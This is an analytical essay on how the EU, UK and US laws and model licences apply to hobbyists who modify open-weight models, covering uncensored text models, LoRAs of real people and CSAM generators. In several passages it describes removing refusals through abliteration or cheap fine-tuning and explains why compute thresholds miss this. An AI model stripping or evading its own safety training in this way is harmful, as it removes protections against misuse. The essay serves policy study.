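A person who supplies a model free of charge can still be a provider under the Act. But placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission lists uploading to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market, but says each case needs its own assessment. It refers readers to the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which occasional supply by a hobbyist is not normally commercial.

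A person who uploads one model and earns nothing from it therefore has a good argument that the Act's duties for providers don't apply. The argument is weaker for Dolphin's maker, who has taken a commission. A prolific account such as huihui-ai may earn nothing from its models, but its uploads would be hard to describe as occasional.

The exemption for open-source models applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and the weights and basic information about the model are public. A licence that allows only non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, as Meta's Llama licences have done. A hobbyist who builds on Llama may therefore lose the exemption because of Meta's terms. An exempt model's licence can still include proportionate safety restrictions, such as a ban on dangerous uses.

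The maker also can't require payment for the model. The guidelines don't mention donations, but an optional donation button is probably acceptable because they allow optional paid services. They treat collecting users' personal data like charging them, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A maker who requires an email address for downloads to screen out abusers can keep the exemption, but not if they also use the addresses for marketing.

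Someone who fine-tunes a model and never shares it hasn't placed anything on the market. The Act separately exempts purely personal use from the duties on users of AI systems. That exemption doesn't cover publishing a model, even one built for fun.

The legal study *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* warns that the Act's treatment of non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning may create loopholes. Limiting the Act's reach is mostly sensible for real hobbyists, because the paperwork would burden them and prevent little harm. The loopholes are more concerning when a business benefits from a model that a volunteer published, since the volunteer may have no duties and the business may not count as the provider.

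### The American state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A person who fine-tuned one of these models would have counted as its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For smaller modifications, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies of its model didn't cause catastrophic harm.

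The fine-tuning figure was close to a third of 10²⁶, so it resembled the rule the Commission later adopted, but with a minimum cost added. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law requires transparency from developers and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

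New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Developers above the revenue figure must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Smaller developers whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish reports on those models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has set up a team to enforce it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

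| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold for a modifier | Home fine-tune of 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | In force | More than a third of the original training | 500,000 times too small |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | About 60 million times too small |
| California SB 53 | In force | No separate test; more than 10²⁶ operations for the model | About 200 million times too small, counted alone |
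| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No separate test; more than 10²⁶ operations for the model | About 200 million times too small, counted alone |

SB 53 measures a model's training compute by adding the original training to any later fine-tuning. Read literally, this might mean that someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has trained a frontier model and must publish a report on it. But the law is aimed at the companies that build such models, so a court might well reject that reading. The 8-billion-weight model in the example is unaffected, because its total is less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations.

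Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 bind only the companies that signed it.

### Is computing the right measure?

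The Commission bases its threshold on computing because computing is fairly easy to estimate, and because a modification that uses a lot of it has probably also used a lot of data, which the copyright policy and the public summary cover. It sets the threshold as a fraction of the computing used to train the original model so that large and small models are treated alike, since the same change takes more computing on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects the number to grow. In its FAQ, it adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

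These are good reasons when the duty is to document training data, since a fine-tune on 10 million tokens leaves little to document. They are much weaker when the concern is safety, because compute measures the effort that went into a change, and removing refusals takes very little. Lermen and colleagues did it for less than $200 and stayed far below the threshold. A company that trained a model on trillions of tokens of Portuguese could cross the threshold even if it carefully preserved the model's refusals.

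*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) raised this objection before the guidelines appeared. It also points out that developers could stop training just below a threshold. Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's abilities. The paper cites research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

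Williams and colleagues suggest a different trigger. Anyone who modifies an already regulated model would have duties if they knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or had other reasons to think their change created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register, then show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken steps to reduce it.

This fits uncensored models much better than a computing threshold does. It would cover someone who deliberately ran Heretic on a regulated model, but generally not someone who accidentally weakened refusals while building a cooking assistant. Its reach would depend on which original models the law regulated. A law limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss the small models that producers mostly choose. If the law regulated every general-purpose model, it could apply to hundreds of pseudonymous producers,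 many of whom couldn't prove that their models were safe.

Enforcement would also remain a problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may ignore duties they can't afford to meet or don't expect anyone to enforce. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and regulating modifiers only if evidence of harm from modified models accumulates. But they found few verifiable cases and note that it is difficult to link a harm to a particular modification.

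Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a computing threshold but also assess whether the change introduces or increases risks. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they class jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications, alongside extensive fine-tuning. Abliteration would presumably count too. They propose simpler compliance for small firms, but their method relies on a formal analysis of how a product might fail, which is more realistic for a business than for a hobbyist.

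Another option is to test how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position and sets no threshold.

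The result would depend heavily on the choice of test. An abliterated model may do about as well as its parent in mathematics and coding, so comparing those abilities could show almost no change. A test like Sokhansanj's, which measured compliance with unsafe requests, would show a very large change. Regulators could run such a test on a few popular models themselves, which would spare hobbyists the cost.

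These alternatives all work less well for models of real people. The maker of a LoRA that depicts a particular woman generally hasn't removed any refusals. Williams and colleagues' wider condition, that the maker had reason to expect unacceptable risk, might still apply to a LoRA advertised for pornography. But their proposal would require that maker to register and to manage the risk, when the obvious remedy is to not publish the model. The EU has taken a more direct approach by banning systems that make sexual deepfakes and CSAM.

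## Can a ban on a kind of tool reach the person who builds it?

A ban on a kind of tool can apply no matter how little computing went into making the tool, so it can cover a LoRA that someone trained at home in 15 minutes. Britain has created two such offences, one for tools that make child abuse images and one for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The EU has banned AI systems that do either. American federal law mostly deals with the images themselves, and constitutional protection of speech limits how far it can go beyond that.

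### The British offence for child abuse image generators

Section 72 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a sentence of 12 months or more puts the offender on the sex offenders' register.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a LoRA. A LoRA does nothing without its base model, but it can still fall within the offence because the offence also covers things that facilitate the creation of images. The images need not show a real child or look like photographs, although the Scottish version of the offence is limited to images that look like photographs. A language model that writes stories about abuse falls outside the offence because it doesn't make images.

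The offence fills a gap that the Home Office describes in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal in the UK, but the models fine-tuned to produce them were not. Someone who trained a model on abuse images could already be prosecuted for having those images, but someone who trained a LoRA on a child's family photographs, intending to combine it with a pornographic model, had committed no such offence until they made a picture. The factsheet mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims of abuse.

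According to a Home Office factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for people who optimise models for abuse images. Courts apply the Act rather than the factsheet, but the Act's wording supports this reading, since a general image model isn't "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images merely because it can create them. A pornographic LoRA that draws its subjects as very young is a harder case. Its maker could claim that the subjects were meant to be adults, and the prosecution would have to rely on evidence such as the training pictures, the LoRA's name and the maker's messages.

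People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. This could protect someone who copies thousands of models in bulk, at least until a model's name or a complaint gives them cause for suspicion. People who make or adapt a generator can't use this defence. Someone who receives a generator without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time.

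Other defences cover the investigation or prevention of crime, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The Act also lets ministers permit organisations to test AI models. Hanson (2025) says in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that this power covers tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Independent safety researchers are in a weaker position. For example, a hobbyist who downloads a suspicious model to see what it does has no such permission and would have to argue that they did it to prevent crime.

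### Builders abroad and hosts

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 already lets courts in England and Wales try UK nationals for certain sexual offences committed abroad. The new Act adds this offence to the list and extends the rule to British companies. A British hobbyist who trains an abuse model in Spain could therefore face trial in England. A foreigner who does the same would be much harder to prosecute. Prosecutors might argue that offering the file to people in Britain amounts to supplying it there, but they would still have to identify the uploader and have them extradited.

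A hub has more protection than its users. It commits no offence by storing a file if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes the file or disables access after finding out. The Act defines an internet service provider broadly enough to include a site such as Hugging Face. A list of links like the one that Transformer sent Hugging Face in July 2025 could give a hub that knowledge. If the hub then left the files online, it would lose its immunity, although a prosecutor would still have to prove the offence and show that British courts had jurisdiction over a foreign company.

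This protection doesn't extend to people who run a service for abusers. Section 77 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a separate offence of providing, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The organiser of a private forum for sharing abuse models could be guilty without having trained any of them. Someone who runs a general-purpose hub and merely moderates it badly would not be, because they lack that intention.

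### Tools for making fake intimate images of adults

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates the offence for "nudification" tools. It covers anyone who builds or modifies a tool for generating "purported intimate images", and anyone who provides one to others or offers to. These are images that appear to be photographs or films of an adult in an intimate state, as Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains. The two offences differ in several ways that matter to a hobbyist:

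| | Child abuse image generators | Intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Possession alone | An offence | Not an offence |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Test of what the thing is for | Whether someone made or adapted it for use in creating abuse images | What a reasonable person would think, given all the circumstances |
| Main defence | Not knowing or having cause to suspect, except for makers | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
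| Where it applies | Whole of the UK, under three parallel provisions | England and Wales |

The reasonable-person test makes it harder for a maker to rely on a disclaimer. If a LoRA is posted with an actress's name, a pornographic sample picture and the words "for artistic use only", the picture will probably count for more than the disclaimer. The test also lets a court consider where the maker posted the file and what else was in the same collection.

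Ministers intended the offence to be broad. Hanson and Levitt (2026) state in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it covers AI models as well as apps and websites, whether or not the people in the images consent. An adult performer who publishes a LoRA for making nude pictures of herself could therefore fall within the offence, and would have to rely on the defence that she took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who hadn't agreed.

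That defence works best for someone who runs a service. The author of an online demo can check pictures before showing them to users, block certain requests and close the demo if the checks fail. None of this is possible once a LoRA is on someone else's computer. A court might decide that a maker with so little control over a sexual LoRA should not have published it, or it might accept that a maker who restricted downloads and answered complaints had done everything reasonable. The Act gives no examples of reasonable steps, so the term is as uncertain as Australia's "appropriate steps", and here someone could go to prison depending on how a court interprets it.

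General image editors are also difficult cases. Seven of the nine models that AI Forensics tested complied with a request to undress a woman, but a reasonable person might well think their demos were for restoring photographs or changing backgrounds. If so, the people who made the demos commit no offence, however badly others use them. A demo called "clothes remover" would be a much easier case.

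Separate offences apply to people who use such tools. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a purported intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without that adult's consent. A maker who tests a celebrity LoRA by generating a nude picture could therefore commit one offence by running the test and another by publishing the file.

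### Which offences are in force?

The nudification offence took effect on 29 June 2026. The offence for child abuse image generators did not take effect that day, although some law firms gave that date for the whole Act. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, warned a few days later that only certain provisions had started.

Under section 255 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, some sections started automatically, either on the day the Act became law (29 April 2026) or two months later. Section 72 isn't one of them, so it starts only when a minister makes regulations. The Scottish and Northern Irish versions need separate decisions by their own governments. On 25 August 2026, the official text still marked all three versions as not in force.

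The provisions may have come into force since. On 6 November, the official contents page of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mentioned a further set of regulations, but only in connection with section 242, so it doesn't settle whether section 72 is in force. Anyone who needs to know whether the offence applies to something done after August should check the commencement regulations rather than a summary of the Act.

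The delay gives people who already have such a model time to delete it. Once the possession offence starts, keeping the file will be a crime even for someone who made or downloaded it years earlier. There is no equivalent possession offence for nudification tools, so a person who downloaded one can keep it, provided they don't share it or use it illegally. But a prosecutor could argue that someone who uploaded a nudification LoRA before 29 June and left it online is still offering to supply it.

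### The EU ban on AI systems

The EU instead added a ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material, or one that could foreseeably make it if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A separate rule prohibits using a system to make it.

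The second rule for providers goes further than the British offence. The author of a general photo editor may never have meant it to undress anyone, but can now easily foresee that people will try to use it that way. Few of the demos that AI Forensics examined checked their output, and authors who supply such demos commercially in the EU would now have a strong reason to add a check.

For the maker of a LoRA, however, the ban has two gaps. It applies to AI systems, and the Act's preamble explains that a model is not a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A LoRA is even less complete, since it can't produce anything without a base model. A LoRA uploaded as a bare file is therefore probably not an AI system, but a demo that combines it with a base model and an upload button probably is.

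A regulator could object that this makes the ban easy to avoid, since a maker can publish the parts and leave users to assemble them. The regulator might also treat a LoRA, a base model and a ready-made set of instructions as one system if the maker distributes them together. The original version of the European Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, predates this ban and so could not settle the question.

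The other gap is that "placing on the market" requires a commercial activity. An occasional hobbyist therefore has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply, as with the Act's duties on model providers, but someone who sells LoRAs or takes paid requests does not. An open-source licence makes no difference, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

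The rule on use has a similar limit, since the AI Act generally doesn't cover people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. That leaves them to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes without consent in certain circumstances.

The AI Act's penalties are also fines rather than prison sentences. The maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A fine that large could matter a great deal to a commercial nudify service, but a hobbyist with few assets would probably worry more about a British prosecution.

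### American law and the limits on it

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it.

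None of this applies to a model file, because a LoRA isn't an image. A woman who finds a LoRA of herself on a hub can use the Act to have an explicit sample picture taken down, but the LoRA can stay. The LoRA's maker might be guilty of aiding a crime that someone else commits with it, but prosecutors would generally have to prove that the maker intended to help. That is hard when an anonymous stranger downloads the file months later.

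Some states have gone further. Since July 2025, it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse material. This is close to the British offence, though "specifically designed" may make it narrower. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, extends civil liability for sexual deepfakes to people who knowingly help to create them, and lets public prosecutors sue. It mainly targets nudify services and the companies that keep them running. A state law may also be of little use against an uploader in another country.

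The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits what these laws can do. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that covered even images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Congress then passed a law banning obscene images of child abuse, whether or not the child exists.

Prosecutors used that law against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man charged in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court held that people have a right to possess obscene material in their own homes. The judge let stand the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government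 appealed the dismissal.

The ruling concerned pictures, not models, but if someone may keep such images at home, it is harder to justify punishing them for keeping software that could make the images. A ban on publishing the software is easier to defend because *Stanley* protects private possession, not distribution. Tennessee's possession offence therefore looks more vulnerable than its distribution offence.

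The argument is much weaker if the model depicts a real child. Federal appeals courts have upheld convictions for sexual images made by altering pictures of identifiable children, because these images harm the children even if nobody abused them to make the images. A state could argue that a LoRA of a particular child harms that child in the same way.

Makers might also argue that the weights themselves are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights less well, since people can't read them the way they read source code. Even if courts protected weights too, a government could still restrict them if it had a strong enough reason and a narrow enough rule. A ban on models of real people, whatever their purpose, would be harder to defend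 than a ban on models made specifically for child abuse images.

### Three uploads

The differences are easiest to see with three files a hobbyist might upload: a general text model with its refusals removed, a LoRA of a film star, and an image model adapted to produce CSAM. The LoRA has two rows because the result depends on its purpose.

| Upload | British offences | EU ban | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
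| Uncensored text model | Neither applies | Unlikely to apply | No ban on the file |
| LoRA of a film star, for ordinary portraits | Probably legal | Bare file probably not covered | No ban on the file |
| LoRA of a film star, for pornography | An offence in England and Wales unless the maker took all reasonable steps | Bare file probably not covered; a working demo could be | No ban on the file; explicit samples can be a crime |
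| Image model adapted for CSAM | An offence to make, possess or share once section 72 is in force | Bare file doubtful; a working demo could be covered | No specific ban on the file; images and training data can be criminal |

These bans hardly apply to the text model. It may help someone write malware or a phishing email, but none of the bans covers those uses. The Crime and Policing Act, however, widens an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include advice on creating child abuse images. A prosecutor could argue that a language model contains such advice because it will write it on request. That would be a strained use of a law meant for documents, and it could criminalise people who have never asked the model for such advice.

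In Britain, how the maker presents the film star LoRA matters most. A portrait LoRA and a pornographic one may be nearly identical files, since another user can add the pornography by choosing a different base model. The reasonable-person test therefore catches makers who advertise what they are doing more easily than those who don't. Like Hugging Face's policy, this gives makers an incentive to choose a bland name, though a court could also look at any archive page that directs users to the file.

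Civitai's rule was much easier to apply than any of these laws because it banned models of real people for all purposes. The laws leave more room for satire and fan art, but someone has to decide what each LoRA is for.

The third upload has the least claim to protection, but the result still depends on what the maker has done. If they trained the model on abuse images, possessing those images is a crime in Britain and the US regardless of any law on tools. The British offence makes the biggest difference if they used lawful pictures and never generated anything, because police who find the model on a seized computer won't need to find an abuse image as well. The offence doesn't help police find the computer, so someone who works alone and never uploads the file is still unlikely to be detected.

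### Have prosecutors used these laws against model makers?

There has been little time to prosecute anyone under the tool bans, so a lack of convictions would not yet show that they had failed. Section 72 had not taken effect by late August 2026, so nobody could have been charged under it by then. The nudification offence is five months old, and the Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. The EU ban has applied for less than a week.

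Some better-known earlier cases concern images or commercial services rather than model files. Anderegg was accused of making, possessing and sending pictures. A British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison in October 2024 for offences that included using AI-assisted software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, some of which he sold. His customers supplied many of the photographs. Under section 72, prosecutors could bring an additional charge against a future offender like Nelson who had also adapted a model for the work.

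San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 under consumer-protection law rather than a ban on the technology. Several of the sites later shut down or blocked visitors from the city's area, and one company agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. The city attorney could pursue these businesses because they had websites, customers and payments to trace, but a person who uploads one LoRA under a pseudonym may have none of these.

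## Can the original developer control what others do to its model?

The company that trained the original model can act before anyone modifies it, whereas prosecutors have to find the person who built an illegal tool. The company can attach conditions to the model's licence or try to build a model that stays safe when others change it. Licence conditions often disappear as models pass from one person to the next, and several large developers have recently stopped imposing them. Technical measures are more promising for text models that could reveal dangerous knowledge, but they do little about LoRAs of real people.

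### What the licences allow

A licence gives people permission to copy, change and share a model, usually on conditions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT have few conditions. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), anyone who redistributes a model under one of them must include the full licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices. These licences don't restrict what people use the model for, so removing its refusals doesn't breach them. For example, Mistral published Mistral-Small-24B under Apache 2.0, so Dolphin's maker didn't need special permission to uncensor it.

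Other licences restrict use. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) resemble open-source licences but ban particular uses, such as surveillance or misinformation. The first versions of Stable Diffusion came with one. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* include similar restrictions for earlier Gemma models. People may not use Gemma or its derivatives for the purposes listed in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), "nor allow others" to do so. The list includes pornography and sexual chatbots, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg note in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Someone who publishes an erotic role-play version of Gemma 3 therefore probably breaches the terms, even if they never chat with it themselves.

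Developers train refusals partly to back up these rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers use human feedback to make their models less likely to produce content that violates their policies. Someone who removes the refusals leaves the developer with only the licence to rely on, but doesn't always breach it. RAIL licences mostly restrict what people do with a model, and editing its weights isn't in itself a harmful use. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 is stricter and prohibits intentionally removing safety measures. Google's older Gemma policy prohibits attempts to circumvent "safety filters", and lawyers could argue over whether that includes refusals trained into the model.

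NVIDIA's Open Model License (2025) goes further. Anyone who disables a safety guardrail, or makes it less effective, automatically loses their rights under the licence unless they replace it with a similar one. The clause doesn't mention intent, so a hobbyist who accidentally weakened a model's refusals while training a cooking assistant could lose those rights without knowing it.

Amazon's licence for Ergo, a coding model released on 1 December 2026, forbids deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. A day later, KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported that versions without the safeguards were already on Hugging Face. Few hobbyists can run them at home, because even the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes.

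| Licence | Examples | Restricts use? | Does removing refusals breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | No | No |
| RAIL family | Early Stable Diffusion | Yes | Usually not by itself |
| Gemma terms | Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Yes | Arguably |
| Llama 3.2 licence | Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes, if intentional |
| NVIDIA's October 2025 licence | Some NVIDIA models | Yes | Yes, unless the user adds a similar guardrail |
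| Amazon's Ergo licence | Ergo | Yes | Yes, if deliberate |

In December 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences without use restrictions were losing download share, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. But several large developers have since moved towards fewer restrictions. Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the new models would use Apache 2.0, which it recommends for its "well-understood terms". Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. An April agreement from NVIDIA (2026) has no guardrail clause. According to OpenMDW (2026), NVIDIA said in May that future models in four of its families would use OpenMDW, another permissive licence.

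Alibaba and DeepSeek had already released Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 under permissive licences in 2025. Since Qwen is now the most common starting point for uncensored models, many of the people who make them are not bound by any use restriction. The older restrictions still apply to the older models.

### Do the terms survive from one model to the next?

Laufer and colleagues collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked modified models to their parents. The licence label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, or to licences that let people use a work freely if they share their changes on the same terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT most often replaced Gemma's terms.

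Google allowed people to put different terms on their own modifications as long as these didn't conflict with the original agreement, so a new label isn't always a breach. But an MIT label suggests to the next user that they can do anything with the model, which conflicts with a list of banned uses.

The other 85% of pairs don't show that people obeyed the licence either. If someone abliterates a Llama model and keeps the Llama label, the study counts the licence as unchanged, even though making the model may have broken Meta's rules.

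Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs makers' fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain much of the pattern, since a maker who lets software write a model's description may not have thought much about the licence either. The modified models' descriptions were on average about half as long as those of the parent models, and about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

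Developers who build models into applications almost never keep the models' AI-specific licence terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, checked the code to confirm that each program loaded the model, and compared the licences. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a program. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had AI-specific terms but the program had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with AI-specific terms kept those terms.

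The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. Using two other sets of compatibility rules, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links, but those rules were written for ordinary software and largely miss AI-specific restrictions. The higher figure may still overstate the number of breaches, because many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. In those cases the programmer never distributes the model and can license their own code as they like. The study is better evidence that users of these programs seldom see the model's restrictions than that the programmers broke the law.

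People don't reliably meet even the small requirements of permissive licences. In the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Only 5.75% of the applications built on models with both kept the notice. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists, with only 1.5% of their models and datasets complying.

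Adding a licence file takes about a minute and doesn't stop anyone from doing what they want, so most people who left it out were probably neglectful rather than defiant. A hub could fix much of the problem by automatically copying the file from parent model to child model. More people would then know about a ban on harmful uses, but they wouldn't have any more reason to obey it.

### Have developers enforced their restrictions?

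No well-known case involves a developer suing a hobbyist for removing a model's refusals. Developers may have privately asked hubs to delete files, which would leave little public trace. But uncensored versions of Llama have been on Hugging Face for years, where a keyword search would find them, so Meta evidently hasn't tried hard to remove them.

The closest cases concern leaked models rather than use restrictions. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of the first Llama model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. After Meta sent a copyright notice, GitHub took down a programmer's tool for downloading the weights, but they continued to circulate. When a user posted a leaked Mistral model on Hugging Face in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive only suggested, on the model's page, that the uploader credit the company.

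A developer that did sue would face several obstacles. Courts have treated the conditions of open-source software licences as enforceable under copyright law, but it isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer calculates them. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who gets a copy of Llama from a redistributor may never have seen Meta's terms. The developer would also struggle to prove that it lost money because someone misused a model it gives away.

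The developer would then have to identify the hobbyist and choose a court. NVIDIA's licences send most disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which is of little use against a pseudonymous uploader in another country. Amazon's licence for Ergo doesn't specify a court, according to KIberblick. A copyright notice to the hub is much cheaper than a lawsuit and doesn't require the uploader's name, but it too depends on the developer having a valid copyright claim.

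Developers also have commercial reasons not to sue. They release weights partly because they want people to build on them, and suing a volunteer could drive others to a competitor's model.

Use restrictions have had more effect on companies. Civitai, which had a business to protect, complied when Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models. Amazon's licence requires a business that sells access to Ergo to have a separate contract if its total revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. A developer could use a similar clause to refuse large companies permission to sell an uncensored version.

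NVIDIA will have an unusual advantage if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, because it won't need to go to court to delete models that breach its licences. But under its newer licences, removing a model's refusals is no longer a breach.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A licence works only if people obey it, but some technical measures can reduce harm even if they don't. For example, a developer can try to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by filtering the relevant text out of its training data. If someone later removes the model's refusals (abliteration), it will no longer refuse questions about these weapons, but it can't give useful answers unless it knows the subject.

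O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected by existing methods could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

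Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the estimate C ≈ 6PD. A graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second would need almost three days. A hobbyist can therefore do the computing, but collecting that much specialist text and judging the results takes much more skill than running Heretic. Filtering can make a difference to what hobbyists publish even if it doesn't stop every expert.

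Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that developers can't easily find every harmful passage in such large collections of text. They also report that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A model can learn to write offensive text from ordinary sources, and a hobbyist could teach it to do so with few examples.

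How much useful ability a model loses depends on the subject removed. Removing a narrow part of biology may inconvenience some researchers but leave most users unaffected. Hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate work because the skills overlap with those of programmers and security testers. Leaving those skills out of GLM-5.3, for example, would have defeated one of the model's purposes. Filtering out weapons knowledge also wouldn't prevent phishing emails, which any fluent model can write.

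This filtering would have little effect on what most hobbyists do. A model without useful information about biological weapons can still write an erotic story or a convincing villain. Hobbyists could still remove its refusals, and the models they upload would be less dangerous without any extra work on their part.

### Removing an ability after training

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to leave out before training begins. If tests of the finished model reveal a dangerous ability, retraining it from scratch could be extremely expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to remove selected knowledge or skills from existing weights, a process called unlearning.

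Drew Proud and Nick Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested several such methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) sets two requirements for an edited model. The loss of other abilities must stay within a set limit, and the score on the dangerous task must stay at or below a set threshold even after the most effective attack within a fixed budget.

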